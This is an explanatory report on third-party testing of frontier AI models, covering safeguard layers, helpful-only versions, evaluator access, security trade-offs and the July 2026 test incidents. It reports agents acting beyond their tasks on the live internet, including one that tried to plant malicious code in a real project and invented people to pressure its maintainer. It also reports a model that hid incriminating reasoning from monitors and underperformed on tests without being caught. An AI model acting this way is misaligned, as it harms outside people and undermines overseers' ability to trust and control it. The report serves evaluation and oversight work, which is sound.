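# Third-party testing of frontier AI models through API access, and what tests of safeguarded models cannot show

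## Models with and without safeguards, and who tests them

Third-party testing of frontier AI models is testing by someone other than the company that built them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government institutes, nonprofits and private companies test these models out of concern that they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could themselves act against their developers' wishes. Testers usually work through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive its outputs without having a copy of the model.

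Ordinary API users get a model with safeguards, or mitigations, which are anything the developer has added to stop harmful use. Testing that version shows what gets past the safeguards, but the model without them may be able to do much more. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the published evaluations and found that outsiders mostly tested the safeguarded version. That was a fair summary in early 2025 but is only partly true now. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Any claim about what outsiders can see therefore needs to specify the date, the model and the evaluator.

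### The layers of safeguards

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further until it declines harmful requests. This further training uses examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and people's ratings of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The effect is stored in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so every copy of the weights includes it.

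The developer can then add classifiers, which are separate systems that screen the user's request, the model's answer or the model's internal activity, and can block an answer. To the user, a block by a classifier can look the same as a refusal by the model. Bowen and colleagues define refusal as a non-informative response, whether it comes from the trained weights or from a classifier behind the API.

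The last layer is account monitoring, in which the developer watches how an account uses the model over time and can restrict or close the account. Monitoring can catch what a filter on single messages misses, such as a harmful project broken into harmless-looking questions. Unless the developer has made an exception, it can also flag an evaluator, whose traffic may look a lot like an attacker's.

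An API user encounters all of these layers. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own hardware encounters only the refusal training, and can often remove that with a little further training. Safety rules can also be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can read the system prompt can better tell whether the model failed to answer because it was unable to or because its instructions forbade it.

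### Pre-mitigation, post-mitigation and helpful-only models

A post-mitigation model is the model with its safeguards on, and a pre-mitigation model is the same model without them. Bowen and colleagues take "pre-mitigation" to mean that the model refuses no requests. They add that it should do at least as well as the post-mitigation model on uncontroversial tasks, which neither version has a reason to refuse.

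The term "pre-mitigation model" roughly fits when the safeguards are classifiers and monitoring, since the developer can switch them off and get back the model as it was. Refusal training is harder to undo. Developers may train a model for several goals in the same stage, so that it learns to follow instructions, write better code and refuse dangerous requests all at once. In that case no checkpoint (a saved version from one point in training) has the final model's full skill and none of its refusals. An early checkpoint may refuse less, but it is also less finished. To get a pre-mitigation model, the developer has to train a version to answer every request, which is called a helpful-only model.

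A helpful-only model can be a poor stand-in for the released model. The requirement about uncontroversial tasks provides a rough check. If the helpful-only version does worse than the released model at ordinary chemistry, its score on dangerous chemistry is probably too low as well. It is also hard to tell from the label alone how often a model refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without making clear how often that version still refused, and that Meta had run cybersecurity tests on models "without guardrails" that still refused. Publishing the refusal rate next to the score would resolve most of this uncertainty.

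### Channel, version and timing

"API access" does not necessarily mean "access to the safeguarded model", though people often use the first phrase to mean the second. Three questions are involved, and the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

The *channel* is how the evaluator reaches the model. Besides using the API, an evaluator can work on the developer's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such visit. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two staff members of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. An evaluator can also hold a copy of the model's weights, which anyone can do if the developer has published them.

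A model's *version* depends on which safeguards are on. An API can serve a helpful-only model as easily as any other, and the developer can switch off the classifiers for one customer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for a helpful-only version alongside the one due for release, safeguards that it can turn on and off, and an API that lets it fine-tune the model (train it further on its own data). Conversely, an evaluator working in the developer's office may still be testing a model with its safeguards on.

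The *timing* is whether the test happens before or after release. Testing usually happens after release, when anyone can buy access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. Testing before release needs the developer's consent. It can influence the decision to release, but the model may still change after the test, so the results may describe a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

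The length of access also matters. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting; manual work to draw out a model's abilities takes another one to two weeks; full expert testing can take several weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days of access instead of weeks, which leaves time for little beyond the automated tests.

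Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in September 2026 that even a long testing period just before release comes too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. This seems right for harm a model can do inside the developer's own systems, but for misuse by customers, a test is still most useful just before release.

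### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Access also varies in how much of the model the evaluator can see. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This is enough to ask a model a thousand biology questions and grade its answers. Charnock and colleagues also count testing helpful-only models or turning off classifiers as black-box access, because neither shows the evaluator the model's internals. Black-box access to a helpful-only model can therefore reveal more about dangerous abilities than deeper access to a model that keeps refusing.

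*Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals or fine-tune it. The internals may include log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model gives a certain one-line answer with probability 0.001. An evaluator who samples 100 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer at least once, since 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the 0.001 directly from the sum of the values for the answer's tokens. But the evaluator has to know which answer to look for, and a long answer can be worded in many ways. Fine-tuning avoids this problem. The evaluator trains the model on examples from the field in question and sees whether it then does better.

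*White-box* access is full access to a model's internals. The evaluator can read the model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change the output. With these, the evaluator can search for an internal change that turns a refusal into an answer, without having to find a prompt that does so. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer some white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

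### Tests of capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do. The AI Security Institute uses automatically graded question sets and "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model works as an agent and must find a hidden string in a target computer system. It also has experts probe the model by hand, and runs studies that compare people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning, so a low score may just mean that the testers did too little of it.

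A safeguard test measures what a user can get from the model as released. Testers usually look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Safeguard results can change independently of capability results, so models can become more able to do harm even as that ability becomes harder for users to reach. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 UK government press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, includes both kinds of result. The capability result is that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The safeguard result is that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations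 of models.

Trouble starts when someone runs a capability test on a safeguarded model. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model would get right if it answered them all, and *r* the share it refuses. If refusals fall evenly over the questions, the score is

score = (1 − *r*) × *a*.

A model can score 20% because it refuses nothing and can correctly answer a fifth of the questions (*r* = 0, *a* = 0.2), or because it refuses three quarters of the questions and can correctly answer four fifths of them (*r* = 0.75, *a* = 0.8). Counting the refusals is only a limited help, because they are concentrated among the most dangerous questions, which are the ones the evaluator cares about. The AI Security Institute therefore lists breaking safeguards among its methods of elicitation. An evaluator without a helpful-only model must jailbreak the safeguarded model to find out what it can do, so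 the result depends partly on how good the jailbreak is.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. A helpful-only model is probably the wrong model for these tests, since its different training may have changed the tendencies they measure. A typical weakness of propensity tests is evaluation awareness, which means the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in the test and behave differently in use, and therefore asks for white-box access.

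### The main evaluators

The UK **AI Security Institute** (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a publicly funded government body. It tests whether models can be misused in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, how they affect society, how autonomously they can act, and how strong their safeguards are. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

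Its American counterpart is the **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It tests for capabilities that bear on national security, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* mentions. It gets $10 million a year from the US government, about an eighth of AISI's budget. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio, gives that figure and adds that the center has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

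**METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves and, more recently, whether they might take actions no human intended. Most of its funding comes from donors, including AISI, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Of the 15 evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, had no company involvement.

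**Apollo Research** tests mainly for scheming, and has a different view of payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, with money from investors for a separate product business and some continued philanthropic support (Apollo Research, 2026).

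**SecureBio**, a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. The AI Safety Fund has provided part of its funding for evaluating AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists the fund's grants in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. **Irregular**, formerly Pattern Labs, is a venture-backed security company that tests models' skill at cyberattacks and works for AI developers.

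An evaluator that takes no fee from a company still depends on it for access to the model, which can limit the evaluator's independence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this led to both short testing windows and limited API access.

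## What access evaluators have been given

### From GPT-4 to early 2025

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. OpenAI had also recruited outside experts for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. An invited expert might spend ten hours on this, while an evaluation organization brings a suite of graded tasks that can take thousands of hours to build.

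Testing of this kind did not become routine immediately. In 2024 critics complained that the laboratories hardly used outside evaluators before release. METR seemed to have had no special access since its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the only recent case the critics could find was Google DeepMind sharing a model with AISI on limited terms. They overlooked another case, which Google described deep inside a long technical report. Google had given outside groups several weeks with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off.

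By September 2024, METR was again testing unreleased OpenAI models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, puts METR's time with o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, at six days. miclchen compiled the figures from public documents with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong.

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reported that outsiders mostly tested safeguarded models. They cited METR's tests of o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AISI's tests of four models that it did not name. In one passage they call this focus "exclusive", which overstates it. Google's testers were an exception, and so were the red-teamers of GPT-4o, who worked with snapshots from different stages of its safety training between March and June 2024. Bowen and colleagues suggest limited access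 as a possible reason for the pattern but do not establish it.

### What developers reported in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, compared how eight developers used external evaluators. It drew on company documents and on the companies' answers to a questionnaire, which asked for the deepest access that any evaluator had received before release. In the July 2025 version, the Future of Life Institute had offered five options, running from shallow to deep:

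- the ordinary API with its filters on
- the API with its filters off
- a helpful-only or base model
- a fine-tuning interface without safety checks
- direct access to activations or weights

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | 2 to 3 weeks | Nine, including METR, AISI and SecureBio |
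| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | None |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | More than 5 weeks | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots through an API; safeguards not stated | Not stated | AISI, Apollo Research |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No mention of external tests | – | – |
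| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention of external tests | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No mention of external tests | – | – |

No developer reported either of the two deepest access options. Most of the answers are self-reported, and the entries for xAI and Z.ai have no other source. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, selected the option for access with filters off. It also answered yes when asked whether it had commissioned outside tests, but then explained that it *intended* to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name.

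These changes are not necessarily contradictions, because the two rounds may have covered different models, as they did for OpenAI (o3 in July, GPT-5 in November). But xAI still named no evaluator in November, so there is no one to ask whether the helpful-only access was given. Z.ai did name an evaluator, a body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and said it had looked at "general safety issues".

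Google's entry draws on its technical report and its questionnaire. It lists the areas that the unnamed evaluators covered, including cybersecurity and biological risks. According to the entry, Google's own experts rated the severity of the evaluators' findings. OpenAI's entry is easier to check because several of the nine evaluators publish their own accounts. The institute found no mention of external tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, but outsiders can still test Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 because their weights are public.

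The comparison also covers data retention and the timing of tests. Anthropic and Google said that they did not keep evaluators' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. A developer that stored an evaluator's questions could learn them, or even train on them, and so spoil the test for later models. xAI and Z.ai said that outside testers had finished before the company put the model into broad internal use. OpenAI's outside testers finished after such use had begun, so their results came too late to prevent harm from it.

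OpenAI described its general policy that same month. By default, it gives evaluators models "intended to be public or production-ready". It provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model or non-public information, when an evaluation requires it. OpenAI does not say who decides whether an evaluation requires deeper access, but presumably OpenAI does, since it controls the access. The organizations that tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without mitigations. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) when the answers alone might not.

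For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had a panel of outside experts use a helpful-only model to try out biological scenarios they had devised, and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. For gpt-oss, whose weights are published, OpenAI did the testing itself by fine-tuning the models to be as dangerous as possible. It then asked outsiders to review the methods and results, saying that few organizations outside the major laboratories could run such experiments. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, but they did not measure the models' abilities independently. An outside organization named in a developer's report may therefore have only reviewed evidence, without testing the model.

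### Access by model and evaluator up to late 2026

The disclosures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in mid-2026, are unusually detailed. METR (2026) reports receiving API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide for its own software for running the model as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Because this account comes from the evaluator, it is better evidence than a company's survey answer, although OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication.

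OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes the other evaluators' access. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, with the biological content filters off. AISI tested the model's cyber skills and its willingness to sabotage safety research, and could read its full chain of thought. It did not have this access for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the models it used for comparison. OpenAI advises caution with comparisons that depend on reading the reasoning, since AISI might find more covert behaviour in the newer model simply because it could see more.

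AISI and four private red-teaming organizations also tried to break the safeguards. They tested the safeguarded system, but could see details of its defences that no attacker would see. One defence is a separate AI model that reads flagged conversations and decides whether to block the answer. The testers could read this monitor's chain of thought and see the classifiers' labels as they appeared, and AISI also had the exact wording of the policy. Access to the monitor's chain of thought is different from access to the main model's, though the same phrase can describe both. Seeing the defences helps testers find holes in them much faster, but does not by itself show what the main model could do without safeguards.

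The table covers some of the better-documented tests from 2024 to mid-2026. Most of the testing times for models before GPT-5.6 come from miclchen. "Not stated" means that the disclosures used for that row don't include the detail.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Version tested | Model's chain of thought seen? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | Safeguarded, according to Bowen and colleagues | Not stated | 6 days |
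| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Preview version, filters off | Not stated | 3 to 5 weeks at most |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Pre-release checkpoints; safeguards not stated | OpenAI gave this to several testers without naming them | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Cyber and biology testers | With and without mitigations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | AISI | Early snapshot; safeguards not stated | Not stated | A week or less |
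| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshot; safeguards not stated | Not stated | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints; safeguards not stated | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Yes, raw | Not stated |
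| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | SecureBio | Two checkpoints and "railfree" version, biology filters off | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | AISI, cyber and sabotage tests | Early access; safeguards not stated | Yes, full | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | AISI, safeguard tests | Safeguarded, with a view of the defences | Monitor's reasoning; main model's not stated | Several rounds, days not stated |
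| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Four private red-teaming organizations | Safeguarded, with a view of the defences | Monitor's reasoning; main model's not stated | More than a month, from 3 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's outside testers included Gray Swan, which makes automated red-teaming tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the two companies' joint work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also mentions tests by AISI and Apollo Research. In AISI's tests, the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks outside the scope of its task, even when the instructions stated that scope explicitly.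 The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had run such tests on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

Access to the chain of thought may also be less useful for evaluating Astra than for evaluating earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. Still, an evaluator with the same access to both models would have weaker grounds for ruling out sandbagging in Astra.

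### How long evaluators had

Testing times have gone down as well as up. METR had about a week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. AISI had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures, mostly from miclchen, cover too few models to establish an industry trend, but they are consistent with some testers' complaint to Axios about shorter access.

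The reported access times measure different things. OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reported three weeks, and the two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks and it delivered preliminary results on 1 August. The US government's testers had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. The three to five weeks reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro do not apply to everyone who tested it, because the Future of Life Institute asked only for the longest period that any evaluator had.

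Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run public benchmarks and try basic prompts and attacks, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build software tools suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. A short test can therefore reveal obvious dangers, but a low score on one is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This was probably more useful to readers than reporting no problems on the basis of unsuitable tests, but it meant the model launched without Apollo's judgement.

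Time also limits how often an evaluator can repeat a long task. In one of AISI's tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Forty attempts with the same share of successes would narrow it to about 55% to 82%. Query caps also limit repetition. OpenAI, Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators had higher limits than ordinary customers, while Z.ai reported no limits.

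Access to log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because the evaluator then needs fewer samples. Extra documents help less, because an evaluator with only a few days may not have time to use them. Few of the documented testing periods clearly reach the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

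### Undefined terms and missing details

Developers and evaluators describe access without safeguards in several ways and rarely define their terms. Neither METR nor OpenAI explains what "railfree" means. SecureBio had a railfree version and also had the biological filters turned off, which suggests that "railfree" refers to a change in the model itself, probably the removal of its refusal training. Neither document gives figures for how often the railfree version still refused. "Filters off", the deepest access Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most likely leaves refusal training in place. OpenAI's phrase "models with fewer mitigations" is unclear about which mitigations remain.

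The questionnaire option that OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all chose covers both helpful-only models and base models. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it may refuse very little and still do badly on a test because it does not stick to the task. A company could therefore truthfully choose this option after giving evaluators a model whose test results understate what the finished model can do. The answer also describes only the deepest access that any evaluator had, so OpenAI's answer for GPT-5 does not mean that METR or Apollo Research had a helpful-only model.

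Missing details are just as hard to interpret. An evaluator may have had access to a model without safeguards and be unable to say so. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. The 2024 critics missed Google's outside testers even though Google had described them in print. In its May 2026 statement about models with reduced safeguards, NIST did not name the models.

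Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and the model solved 19. OpenAI reports the score without saying whether the cyber safeguards were on, so some of the 178 failures may have been refusals or blocked answers.

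## Why developers limit access, and what happened in the 2026 tests

Developers give several reasons for limiting outside testers to an API or to a model with its safeguards on. A model that answers every request would be dangerous if misused, a model's internals are trade secrets, and working with testers takes time and computing power. Developers gained another reason in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real targets over the internet during tests by outside evaluators.

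### The developers' reasons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies approach outside testing. The forum says evaluators should get "only the minimum information necessary" and companies should protect their training data and model weights. Evaluators who get a model with fewer safeguards than the release version should offer security guarantees in return. The forum accepts that such a version may help in testing what a model can do, but thinks a "representative" version and the existing documentation may be enough.

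The forum argues for testing a representative version because the results then reflect what the model will do in real use, while an unfinished version may have quirks of its own. This is convincing for a test of safeguards, which has to include them, but much less convincing for a capability test, which refusals can distort.

Limited resources are another reason. According to the forum, repeating all of a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and an exact repetition may require techniques or infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Few organizations can do this work, and few experts understand both elicitation and a field such as biology. These limits mostly restrict how many evaluators a developer can work with, and they aren't a reason to give the safeguarded version to an evaluator who already has an account.

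Making a special version takes little work if the developer only has to switch off a classifier. Training a helpful-only model is more expensive, but a developer that makes one for its own tests has already paid for the training. Expense is a better reason to limit access for a developer that has never made a helpful-only model, although that developer probably doesn't know what its model can do without refusals either.

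Release schedules also affect testing, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6, though the forum does not list them among its reasons for limiting access. A developer that finishes a model shortly before its launch date has to delay the launch, shorten the tests or give evaluators an earlier checkpoint. This is a commercial problem that better security at the evaluator's end would not solve.

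### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the security reasons in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and expert consultations with a total of 39 people, some from frontier developers. It does not cover models with published weights or testing by government regulators.

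Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against types of risk. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps an attack without being the main means, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Some of the risks need explaining:

- *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how a developer made a model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation* means changing the model itself, for example by planting a hidden backdoor.
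- *Weaponization* means using the model to do harm in the real world.
- *Access persistence* means that an evaluator's access keeps working after the agreed period.

| Type of access | What the evaluator gets | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing internals | Fine-tuning, editing activations, altering safety controls | Model manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponization, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
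| Computing infrastructure | The servers and networks that run the model | Stolen credentials, access persistence | Model theft, model manipulation, weaponization, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Weights, activations, architecture | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponization, stolen credentials |
| Training data | Data samples and training methods | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Model manipulation, weaponization, stolen credentials |
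| Queries | Answers, log-probabilities, chain of thought | Jailbreaks | Model theft, weaponization, stolen credentials, access persistence |
| Evaluation data and results | Test results, threat models | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen credentials |
| Tools and environment | Code execution, network access, input and output filters | Access persistence | Jailbreaks |
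| Configuration | System prompts and settings | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access persistence |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, because an attacker could tamper with the model directly. They consider queries and evaluation results the least risky. Their ratings support the first conclusion better than the second, since configuration has no high ratings and they rated tools and environment for only two of the eight risks. They describe the ratings as indicative and open to change, so the matrix is more useful for finding risks that need attention than for declaring one type of access safe.

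Some of the ratings also apply to people who aren't evaluators. Queries are rated high for jailbreaks, but any customer can send queries, and evaluators look for jailbreaks so that the developer can fix them. Customers can also attempt distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the ordinary API, so refusing API access to a few evaluators would have made no difference.

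### Version, channel and the evaluator's own security

The matrix has no row for a helpful-only model, which lacks safeguards and would answer questions about making a weapon. An evaluator who sends questions to one through an API still has only query access, which the authors consider one of the least risky types. The matrix therefore can't be used to decide whether evaluators should get such a model. That decision is easier if the harms that come from the model's version are considered separately from those that come from the channel or the evaluator's own security.

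Misuse of a helpful-only model is a harm that comes from the *version* of the model provided. Someone who stole an evaluator's password could ask the model for anything until the developer noticed and closed the account. With a safeguarded model, the thief would get little that customers can't already buy. This is a good reason for care, but developers already take a similar risk with some customers. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation to people doing defensive security work. Mythos 5 doesn't have the safety classifiers of its public counterpart, Fable 5.

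An evaluator who passes similar checks seems no riskier than one of these customers, at least for cyber tests. The comparison is weaker for biology. It is weaker still for a fully helpful-only model, because a permissive model may still refuse many requests.

How easily a model's weights can be stolen depends on the *channel* through which an evaluator gets access. Theft is much easier when the evaluator holds a copy. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take it back. This is the closest case Hurel and colleagues give of a leak from a programme for approved outsiders, and API access would have prevented it. The leak is therefore a good argument for using an API, but it has no bearing on which version of the model the API should serve.

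How much access exposes trade secrets also depends mainly on its type and depth. A developer may reasonably worry about showing its training methods to someone who might later work for a rival. Even an API can leak something. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted part of a commercial language model. But giving testers a helpful-only model instead of a safeguarded one, with the same type of access, should reveal little more about how the developer built it.

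The *evaluator's own security* matters whichever version of a model it has. Its staff can lose passwords, store results carelessly or keep accounts they no longer need. Hurel and colleagues give an example from outside AI testing. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. An evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models would also be an attractive target, because one breach could expose many companies.

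The paper focuses mostly on danger from people. It mentions that a model may misbehave by itself, but sets that risk aside. Its matrix was two months old when AI agents caused several incidents through their access to tools and networks, the area where the matrix has the fewest ratings.

### The incidents of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that went wrong between 25 and 28 July. Agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network, and AISI wanted to compare a new network with an existing one. It did 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world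 harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

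AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker could do. None of the agents broke out of the test environment, but they could not have reached the open-source project without that access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

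AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, but it is harder to say how much this contributed, because AISI reports no comparison runs with them on. The classifiers might have blocked the malicious code, though they would probably have blocked much of the legitimate test as well. If iTnews is right, Anthropic also ships Mythos 5 to invited customers without the public model's classifiers. AISI says that explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour had not previously seemed necessary with alignment-trained models, which suggests that the models it tested had not been trained to comply with every request.

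In some runs, an error in the task instructions made matters worse by leading the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it can't be certain when an agent knew it was dealing with real people. On this evidence, open internet access was the main cause AISI could have removed, and the missing classifiers contributed to an unknown degree.

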